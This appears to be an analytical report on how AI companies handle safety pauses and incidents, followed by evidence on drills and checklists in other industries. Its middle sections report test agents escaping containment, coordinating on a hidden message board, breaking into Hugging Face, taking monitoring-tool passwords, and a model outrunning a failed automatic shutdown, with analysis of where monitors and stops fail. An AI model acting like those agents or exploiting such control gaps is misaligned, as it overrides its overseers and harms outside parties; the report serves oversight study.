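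The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked. OpenAI made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and during a wider push within the industry to slow down, so restraint could win it some credit. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), fifty days after it held back GPT-6.1. When the next version is only weeks away, skipping one is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development. The decision therefore shows that a company can give up a release alone, but it doesn't refute the suggestion by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that no company could slow development alone.

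### What employees fear

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. The number of employees shows that the worry extends beyond a few unhappy employees, but not what share of staff agree.

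In November 2026, Axios reported on internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, drawing on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with them (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that researchers had found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

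Both companies replied on the record. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also objected to keeping the strongest models for internal use only, because a model can do harm inside the company too.

Two dozen sources are enough to show that the argument is going on at both companies, but nobody outside can check the word "many". The fear about profits is a prediction about executives, not an account of a release they forced through, so it deserves less weight than the reports of what happened in tests. There is still some reason to take it seriously, because Anthropic is now a listed company and faces the kind of forecasts that were associated with more injuries in American workplaces. A factory injury is very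 different from a model release, but the temptation to save on safety could be similar.

### A wait that nobody has to justify

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his plan, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

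A fixed wait gives testers time without anyone having to prove danger, which the Challenger engineers were in effect asked to do. It would also bind rivals under the same law, so a careful company would lose less ground by complying. If testers again have a 2% chance a day of finding a dangerous ability, they would find it in 70% of cases within 60 days and in 84% within 90. But somebody would still have to decide which models count as "much stronger", and that is ambiguous in the same way as Anthropic's thresholds. A company might also come to treat day 60 as the day to proceed, whatever the tests had shown.

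David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic does have an interest in the rules it proposes. The objection fits the assessments and outside tests better than it fits the wait. Assessments and tests cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect the leaders. The wait would fall mainly on whoever has the strongest model and would give competitors time to catch up. Asking for it would be odd if Anthropic wanted only to keep its position, unless it expected another company to be in front.

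### Does competition make companies less careful?

The documents show fairly clearly that competition affects what companies are willing to promise. Anthropic withdrew a commitment partly because of its rivals, and OpenAI wrote an exception for them into its framework. The evidence that competition makes companies ignore bad test results is much weaker. In September 2026 OpenAI gave up a release because its own tests had gone badly, so its rivals were not its only concern.

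Both kinds of source are biased, however. Companies announce the models they hold back, but when a model barely passes a doubtful review, the public sees no sign of the doubt unless the model has visible problems after release, as the GPT-4o update did. People who contact reporters are more likely to be worried than satisfied. The assessors now working inside OpenAI could reduce the problem by recording, for every release, how long the tests took, what doubts testers raised and how close the release was to a rival's launch.

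Competition could also cause harm by shortening tests, so that companies miss dangerous abilities. In the example above, a company that tests for seven days instead of 180 would release 87% of the models that have a dangerous ability, even if it always stopped when it found one.

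## How AI companies responded when their models misbehaved

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools.) They did this to look for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to. People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour three times before the break-in.

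### Three warnings about one service

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know of the board |
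| June 27 | Staff following up an automated alert traced odd network activity to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control | They took the service offline, rebuilt it, and restarted hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11 | Nothing yet | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
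| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face passwords | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The team in May had the most useful evidence, 46 days before the break-in. It had seen that agents meant to work separately were in contact, and that the barrier to the internet had failed. This information did not reach the people who later needed it.

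The decision on June 27 is harder to judge fairly. A hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert during one may be only weak evidence of a real breach. But the staff had also found the message board, and stopping would have caused little delay. Suppose a stop would have delayed work by one day, while ignoring a real breach would have delayed it by two weeks, about as long as OpenAI later paused some of its training. Stopping would then be worthwhile if the chance of a real breach was above one in fourteen, or about 7%, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face.

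On July 5 the staff treated the problem as a software break-in. They removed the exposed passwords, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the manufacturer. These are sensible steps against an outside attacker, but this break-in came from the test itself, which OpenAI restarted two days later. By July 8 the agents had internet access and a new message board.

All three warnings involved the same internal service, which supplied agents with software. A list of incidents sorted by service would have shown all three by July 5, and whoever approved the restart could have read it in a few minutes. No single warning showed that agents would attack another company, but together they showed that agents were cooperating, getting past their limits and regaining access, which was reason enough to keep the tests off.

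OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It already used such monitors in July, but not on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring partly by learning from this incident, and other incidents may look different. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and when they received one on June 27, they let the test continue.

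### Six days for the outside investigators

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at the company for six days in total and covered June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, July 7 to 13. Both periods leave out the sighting in May and the discovery on July 19 and 20.

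The three (two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation) had more than a million message-board entries to review. Working eight hours a day, each would have had to read about two entries a second to cover them all. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), they relied heavily on OpenAI's model Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. Greenblatt said that their understanding "shifted greatly" near the end, when they received much fuller data. Their understanding might have changed again if they had had a second week.

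They were studying agents, so the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Much of it embarrasses the company and is therefore probably true. But no independent investigator has questioned the on-call staff about June 27, as the Rogers Commission questioned Thiokol's managers, so we don't know whether they feared delaying the test or thought the alert was harmless.

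METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A log kept from the first odd event would also save outsiders from reconstructing the incident afterwards.

### September 20 in minutes

On September 20 another internal OpenAI model got past the limits of its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the times.

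| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | The monitoring system raised an alert |
| Three minutes later | A person acknowledged it |
| After that | The automatic shutdown failed to stop the run |
| Some two and a half hours later | Somebody stopped the run by hand |

Detection became much faster between July and September. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came more than eleven days after they returned to the internet. In September, the alert came after a quarter of an hour, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after that.

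OpenAI already had a rule, in force since August, that staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was in that class, as an escape to the internet ought to be, staff should have paused the work by minute 45. The work stopped about two hours later. The people on duty may have delayed because they thought the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, having an automatic shutdown did more harm than having none, because it removed their reason to use the manual one.

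For an emergency stop to work, a monitor has to notice the problem, a message has to reach the right system, and every machine in the run has to stop. If there are five steps and each works 98% of the time, the whole stop fails about once in ten attempts. Testing each part separately won't reveal faults in the connections between them. A trial on a small or idle system can also mislead, because large training runs often restart automatically after a fault, which could undo the stop. A realistic test therefore halts a real run at full size, with the usual staff on duty and not warned beforehand. The testers should check that the model has stopped producing output, rather than rely on a record that the command was sent.

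The stop switch must also work against a model that has gained unauthorised access. On July 19, OpenAI's agents obtained passwords belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. A switch that depends on the same passwords might fail during such an incident.

Such tests may interrupt expensive work less than managers fear. If a run saves its progress every hour and takes two hours to restart, stopping it at a random moment loses two and a half hours on average, so one test a month would use about a third of one percent of the running time. Twelve successful tests in a year would still be compatible with a failure rate of 22%, so the company would also need to test on many smaller runs.

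### Three pauses and how they ended

| Pause | What stopped | Known cost | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, before late July | Staff use of one internal model | Delay to its internal use | Limited access, with new monitoring |
| July and August | Risky research runs, then two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Long delays, and extra computing for monitoring | One kind of work at a time, safety research first |
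| Late September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | One model's training abandoned | After repairs and further attacks on the new defences |

The first pause concerned a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case it published its results on a public site, although staff had told it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already copied the idea, and the pause could not reverse that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains how the company restored access. Staff turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can interrupt it. They then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and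 staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor.

This is a sensible first check, but an easy one to pass, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around those same failures. The company added that it had "not observed" any serious evasion in the several weeks since. That was weaker evidence than it sounded, because OpenAI published the statement on July 20, the day its staff discovered that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

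After the Hugging Face discovery, OpenAI first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then cleared each type of work separately. It also paused training for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the company's first pause in development over safety. OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underlined their urgency. It was also concerned about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold even after the two weeks, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. With the same machines, a developer would get about a sixth less done. This loss is ongoing, and a company short of computing power will be tempted to reduce it.

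Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the repairs made after July did not prevent the escape in September. OpenAI had announced the August measures only 33 days earlier. Some work was still on hold then, so the company had not rushed to restart everything, but at least one run had restarted behind a barrier that failed.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume after the September pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Confidence is a poor condition for restarting, because people who want to restart tend to become confident. A list of tests that the defences must pass would be harder to reinterpret. OpenAI did carry out such tests. Its *Securing our frontier model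 training environment*, from October, describes building an offline environment for training and using the company's strongest models to attack the boundaries. OpenAI also abandoned the model from September 20 and planned a new run, a loss which suggests that the restart was more than a formality.

### Thirty-five seconds

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI can now halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if the monitors find that a model has reached the internet. If both measures had worked on September 20, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the escape instead of nearly three hours after it. Noticing the problem and waiting for a person to reply would have taken almost all of those 19 minutes, so an even faster halt would save very little time.

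Staff can also halt only the jobs they know about. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in. They later found another, little-used version and shut it down on July 29. Tracking jobs may therefore matter as much as being able to stop them. In November the company introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way "to track and stop AI workloads".

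In its technical report, OpenAI also promises to centralise incident response. It plans to decide in advance how serious each kind of misbehaviour is, which teams must respond, and who may stop work, warn outsiders and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart would have mattered most in July. If the person approving it had first needed a written explanation of why the agents were in contact, the tests could hardly have resumed on July 7.

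The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what Lund experienced on the Challenger call. Its weak point is false alarms. If one run in 10,000 contains a serious breach, and the monitor catches every breach but also flags 1% of harmless runs, about 99 of every 100 alerts will be false. Staff who have correctly dismissed 99 alerts will probably dismiss the next one quickly, much as pilots stop taking go-around rules seriously. OpenAI could check for this by mixing staged breaches in with the real alerts and counting how many its staff dismiss.

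### The case for continuing a run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI proposed them for large training runs eight days after the September escape. The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the proposed process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case must cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. Another team member then writes a dissent, with any flaws they find and a separate estimate of the risk, and the people in charge of training must answer it. The reviewers include a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

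The three reviewers with vetoes work for the same company, read the same document and answer to the same chief executive, so they are likely to miss the same things. If each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 88% of the time. Reviewers who tend to miss the same flaws would catch it less often. A veto also does nothing if its holder gives it up, as Thiokol did on the Challenger call.

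The guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a fact that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole. This may be their most useful requirement, because an argument that the agents cannot reach the internet no longer holds once one of them has, and in late May nobody was responsible for drawing that conclusion. Another provision pauses training automatically if no one acknowledges an urgent alert in time. It would not have helped on September 20, when a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes and the run continued.

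OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, so it is too early to say whether a reviewer will ever stop a run the company badly wants.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot. Yet in August it saw no need to follow OpenAI's example. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and considered a pause unnecessary as long as the measures in the report held.

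The whole argument depends on that condition, and the escapes are a reason to doubt it, though safeguards may have improved since. Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic for not responding to OpenAI's pause. But neither the number of pauses nor the number of reported incidents shows which company is more careful. If two companies each had ten escapes, and one detected and reported nine while the other detected and reported three, the first would look more dangerous because its monitoring was better.

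A model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test wrongly, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). When one company owns the model and another runs the test, both need to know who can stop the test, and the tester may be reluctant to interrupt a customer's work. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. After September 20, such a law would be much more useful if it also required companies to show that the switch works.

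### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Developers now also face legal deadlines for reporting incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 specifies how many days they have.

| Place | Kind of incident | Time to report |
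|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Illinois lawmakers have passed a bill with a 72-hour limit for critical safety failures, according to CPO Magazine.

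Deciding which deadline applies can take time. California's definition covers a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless a test was designed to bring this out. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents were taking a test, but it was not designed to see whether they would break into another company. Lawyers could need most of the 15 days to decide whether the incident meets the definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so staff may have to classify the same event twice.

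The deadline is counted from when the company discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced it the next day, so it would have easily met even the EU's five-day limit, although the break-in was already nine days old. Under these rules, a company that investigates slowly also has a later deadline. The EU code reduces this problem by also covering incidents that the company has good reason to suspect its model caused. In June, an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, and the authorities didn't hear about it until September. Whether that would miss such a deadline depends on when OpenAI's staff found out.

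Short deadlines could lead to careless reports, just as the FDA's deadlines may have led to hurried approvals. But a report is easier to correct than an approval, and under the EU code companies are expected to file a first report and then update it. Cruise's serious failure in the first hours was leaving out something that more than 100 employees knew. A first report that lists what is known and what is still unknown, and leaves the explanation for later, would avoid most of the danger of careless reporting.

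The people who know most about an incident are usually busy stopping it. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down 311 areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. If the same people must also write to regulators in California and Brussels, one of the two jobs will suffer, so a company should decide beforehand who else will write the report.

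## Trials of drills, simulators and checklists

A practice alarm and a handwritten list helped Mission Control land Apollo 11, but a single success can't show how much such preparation usually helps. To measure that, researchers compare people who have trained with people who haven't. Some ask whether trainees liked the training, others test whether they perform better in a simulation, and a few measure whether fewer people are harmed afterwards. The same training can score well on one measure and badly on another. An organisation that hopes to prevent accidents needs the data on harm, which are the hardest to get because serious harm is rare.

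### Practising under stress

Stress exposure training prepares people for pressure by having them practise under it. Psychologists adapted it from stress inoculation training, a treatment for phobias from the early 1970s. Trainees first learn how stress affects them. They then learn and rehearse ways of coping, such as relaxing or working through a problem in steps, while nothing is at stake. Finally, they use these skills in increasingly realistic conditions. A launch controller might learn how an alarm narrows attention, practise the response in a quiet room, then repeat it with less time, more noise and several faults at once.

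*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. Training correlated at 0.51 with lower anxiety about the task, 0.37 with lower overall anxiety at the time, and 0.30 with better performance. A correlation of 0.30 means a trained person would outperform an untrained one about two times in three.

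Only 11 of the 70 comparisons measured performance, and only one of those took place outside a laboratory. Many of the studies dealt with exam nerves or fear of public speaking. Too few studies increased the stress gradually for Saunders and colleagues to test whether doing so helps, although this is the part of the training that most resembles a control-room drill.

Acting out the skills improved performance more than imagining them did (correlations of 0.48 and 0.16). Extra sessions made people calmer but didn't improve their performance, so a company shouldn't judge a course by how calm its staff feel afterwards. Larger groups gained less. On a line fitted to the results, the benefit to performance disappears at about 15 trainees, but 11 comparisons are too few to trust that number.

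A later meta-analysis of training under pressure, mostly with athletes and police officers, found an improvement of 0.67 standard deviations among 394 participants. This is encouraging for skills that people can repeat many times, but it is weaker evidence about an engineer who has to interpret a strange test result.

### From the simulator to the patient

Medicine has far more trials of simulators. Cook, Hatala and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, pooled 609 studies with 35,226 trainees, who practised on simulators such as mannequins, plastic models and virtual reality systems. The table gives the average benefit over no simulator training, in standard deviations.

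| What the researchers measured | All studies | Randomised trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Skill in a test setting | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Behaviour with real patients | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Effects on patients | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The benefit is smaller for patients than in tests of clinicians. An effect of 0.37 is still worthwhile, since it means a patient of a trained clinician would do better than a patient of an untrained one about 60% of the time. But only 32 of the 609 studies measured patient outcomes, and these outcomes included discomfort and whether a procedure succeeded as well as complications and survival.

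Two-thirds of the studies had no comparison group and tested the same people before and after training. Most tests of skill used the simulator the trainees had practised on, which favours the training. It is also easy to show that training works better than no training, and Cook and colleagues question whether anyone needs more studies of that kind. The results are mainly about manual skill, with 158 studies on keyhole surgery and 33 on communication and teamwork.

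Crew resource management training teaches crews to speak up and share tasks. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (2008), a meta-analysis from aviation psychology, found that trainees rated the courses about 4 out of 5 and that the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies from acute medical care. Trainees rated the training 4.25 out of 5, and their behaviour improved by 1.25 standard deviations, but their attitudes improved by only 0.22. There was not enough evidence to tell whether patients did better or whether the effects lasted.

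Aviation can't easily fill this gap, because airliners crash so rarely. If crews crashed once in a million flights and training halved that rate, researchers would need about 47 million flights by trained crews, and as many by untrained ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The training doesn't guarantee that people speak up. American airlines already had to provide it in 2000, when the first officer at Burbank kept quiet.

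### A checklist in the operating room

A checklist may help in an emergency because people under stress forget things they know. Alex Arriaga and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, with 17 operating-room teams from one teaching hospital and two community hospitals in the Boston area. Each team had anaesthesia staff, nurses, surgical technologists and someone playing the surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013). The teams went through 106 simulated crises, such as a severe allergic reaction, air in the bloodstream, or heavy bleeding followed by a failing heart rhythm (NEJM Clinician).

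Every team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with checklists and the other half from memory. Because each team was compared with itself, the result can't be due to better teams getting the checklists. Teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. After adjustment for the hospital, the type of crisis, learning and fatigue, the risk of missing a step was 72% lower with a checklist (confidence interval 58% to 82%). Every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants said they would want them used if they were the patient.

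If a crisis requires ten steps and missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing another, a team working from memory completes all ten about 7% of the time, compared with about 54% for a team with a checklist. Teams without a checklist also took more than a minute and a half to start chest compressions on a patient whose heart had stopped pumping, according to Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management*.

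The trial used simulated patients and counted completed steps. The checklists named the kind of step the researchers counted, so the result mainly shows that people under pressure will follow a list in front of them. It also shows little about surgeons, because most of the steps were the job of nurses and anaesthetists, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* points out.

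*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomised trial in primary care clinics, where emergency checklists made no significant difference when staff faced simulated emergencies in their own workplace. The researchers suggest that this result differs from Arriaga's because volunteers in a simulation centre may not behave as people do at work. Another possible reason is that some of the problems were with manual skills, for which staff need practice as well as a reminder. Many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask, and staff used the adrenaline injector wrongly in 76% of instances.

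### Bristol's drills and Scotland's

Obstetric drills had a celebrated success that a large trial failed to repeat. In 2000 Southmead Hospital in Bristol began training its midwives and doctors together for emergencies during birth, in a programme now called PROMPT. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2006 that harm to babies had fallen by half. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures.

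| Outcome for the baby | 1998–99, before the drills | 2001–03, after |
|---|---|---|
| Births in the study | 8,430 | 11,030 |
| Poor condition five minutes after birth | 73 (0.87%) | 49 (0.44%) |
| Brain injury from lack of oxygen | 23 (0.27%) | 15 (0.14%) |

At the old rate, about 96 babies in the later group would have been in poor condition, but there were about 47 fewer. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the study had no comparison hospital, so other changes in Bristol around 2000 could have contributed, as could the enthusiasm of the people who invented the programme.

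The THISTLE trial tested the programme without that advantage. Its protocol, *THISTLE*, says that PROMPT needed testing beyond "enthusiastic early adopter single-centres". The researchers randomly assigned twelve large Scottish maternity units, in groups of four, to start dates six months apart. Each unit sent four staff on a two-day course, and those four then trained their colleagues back at the unit.

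Among 87,204 births, the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it. Papageorgiou and colleagues list the trial under "worsened outcomes" for this reason, but the comparison is unfair because births after training came later, when the rate may have been rising anyway. When the trial's researchers adjusted for this trend and used the start dates they had assigned, the odds of poor condition were 21% lower with training (confidence interval 37% lower to 1% higher). Some units had started early and others late, and when the researchers used the actual start dates, the odds were 1% higher (16% lower to 22% higher). What the units taught also varied widely.

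Both analyses are incompatible with a halving of the rate, as in Bristol, but the drills could have been good and reached too few people. If drills halved poor outcomes but reached the staff at only 30% of births, the overall rate would fall by 15%, which is within both intervals.

In their review, Papageorgiou and colleagues count improvements in 37 of 42 studies and conclude that PROMPT works if hospitals use the authentic materials and repeat the training every year. They work at a hospital in Hannover that uses the programme, and they cite its results as support. Nerve injuries there fell from 7 in 48 difficult births to 1 in 23, which could easily be chance, and cases of oxygen shortage rose from 3 to 4. Their review also describes a Cochrane review of 11 randomised trials of emergency training, covering over 300,000 patients, which concluded with low confidence that such training may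 make little or no difference to survival.

When 19 teams of six handled a simulated seizure in a pregnant woman, the faster teams said aloud earlier that it was an emergency, and their members more often repeated instructions back. Members' individual knowledge and skill had no detectable relation to the team's speed. Nineteen teams are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the result is a reason for other industries to train people together as well as hire good ones.

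### The surgical checklist in Ontario

The routine surgical checklist makes a team pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that had introduced it, comparing nearly 4,000 patients treated beforehand with a similar number treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

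Ontario then told all its hospitals to use surgical checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. This rules out a reduction close to the near halving of deaths in the 2009 study, but not a smaller one that would still save many lives.

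Defenders of the checklist blamed the Ontario result on poor uptake. Hospitals there reported using it in almost every operation, but a nurse can tick the boxes while the surgeon is busy with something else. The hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered and had help introducing it. Critics could answer that both studies only compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, and that it is easy to mistake other improvements at eight keen hospitals for the effect of a checklist.

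Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) tested the checklist with a stronger method in two Norwegian hospitals, introducing it to one surgical specialty after another in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though this could have been chance. Since the benefit was still large where staff were properly trained to use the checklist, the 2009 results were probably not just a product of weak method. But the 2009 study probably exaggerated the effect on deaths, and a ministry's order to use the checklist evidently doesn't produce the same benefit.

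Poor uptake can explain away any disappointing result if people raise it only afterwards, so researchers should decide before a trial what counts as proper use and measure it by observation. Poor uptake also matters to a manager deciding what to expect from training. One who sends four people on a two-day course and does nothing more should expect Scotland's results, not Bristol's. The training may still be worth trying given its cost. Southmead spends about €149,000 a year on its drills, or some €23 per birth, and nearly nine-tenths of that pays for staff time.

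### Fake emails at work

For technology companies, the best trial of practice in ordinary work is about phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link. Employees have to make a quick safety decision while busy with something else, though they aren't under acute pressure. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight monthly tests. Employees who clicked on a fake phishing email immediately saw one of four versions of a training page, or only an error message if they were in the control group.

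Trained groups clicked on simulated phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. If a company without a control group sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, it could wrongly credit its training for the drop in clicks.

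Such a small gain does little against a real attacker. If the attacker writes to 20 employees and needs only one to click, cutting each person's chance of clicking from 10% to 8.3% lowers the attacker's chance of success from 88% to 82%. Technical protection that makes a single click harmless would help far more.

One reason for the weak result is that people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. In older laboratory studies with better results, volunteers spent up to 15 minutes on the material. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson may have taught them something, since finishing a static page had no such benefit. But finishing the interactive version meant answering every question, so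 the people who finished may already have been more careful.

### Breaking systems on purpose

Software companies can run a drill on the real system, which a hospital can't. Google has held company-wide disaster recovery tests every year since 2006. Engineers cut off live services or data centres, and the organisers may declare everyone at headquarters out of reach, so that people elsewhere have to take over. Netflix went further with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off its live servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to fix whatever breaks.

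Nobody has run a randomised trial of these exercises, and the companies publish little about results. Netflix did report on one weekend in September 2014, when Amazon, which rents it computers, had to restart many machones to fix a security flaw. Of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, 218 restarted and 22 of those failed to come back online, but the service stayed up. This is one favourable case that the company chose to publish, and Netflix had practised for exactly this kind of failure.

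These tests have an advantage over a training course, however, because finding a fault is useful even without a control group. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab, working late to fix a problem, deleted live data by mistake. The company then discovered that none of its five backup methods was working properly, and it lost about six hours of data. Trying to restore a backup the month before would have exposed the fault in time. The automatic shutdown that failed at OpenAI on September 20 was a similar fault.

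A live test can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply, which the operators continued even though the reactor was far outside the planned conditions. A live test therefore needs a rule for when to stop, and someone not responsible for finishing the test needs the authority to apply it.

### How fast skills fade

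Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results on how well people keep a skill they don't use. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by an average of 1.4 standard deviations, a very large loss. Skill at mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy faded faster than skill at physical tasks and tasks that demand speed. This is a problem for control rooms, where the important but rarely used skill is usually working out what is wrong.

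Few trials of drills follow people for long. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings*, a systematic review, found four studies of drills for operating-room crises, and only one checked, after five months, whether the gains had lasted. In other work, teams trained to handle severe bleeding after birth were still better at it six months later. Ho and colleagues review earlier studies in which gains on security quizzes disappeared after four or five months, or even after one. Forgetting can't explain their own result, though, because employees who had completed the annual security course within the past month fell for the fake emails about as often as those who were more than a year out of date. The course seems to have taught them little about avoiding such emails.

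If the benefit of a drill halves every six months, a team that trains once a year has a quarter of it left just before the next session, while a team that trains every three months still has about 71%. A Dutch model of obstetric training suggests that the first refresher each year helps the most, with one refresher preventing an estimated 8 bad outcomes per 1,000 births and three preventing about 11. Each refresher cost roughly a third as much as the initial course.

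### What a drill leaves out

People in a simulation know that something is about to go wrong, whereas at work they first have to notice the problem among many odd signals that mean nothing. A drill that always begins with a real emergency may make a team respond faster without making it better at telling an emergency from a false alarm. Organisers can correct this by including sessions in which the right decision is to carry on.

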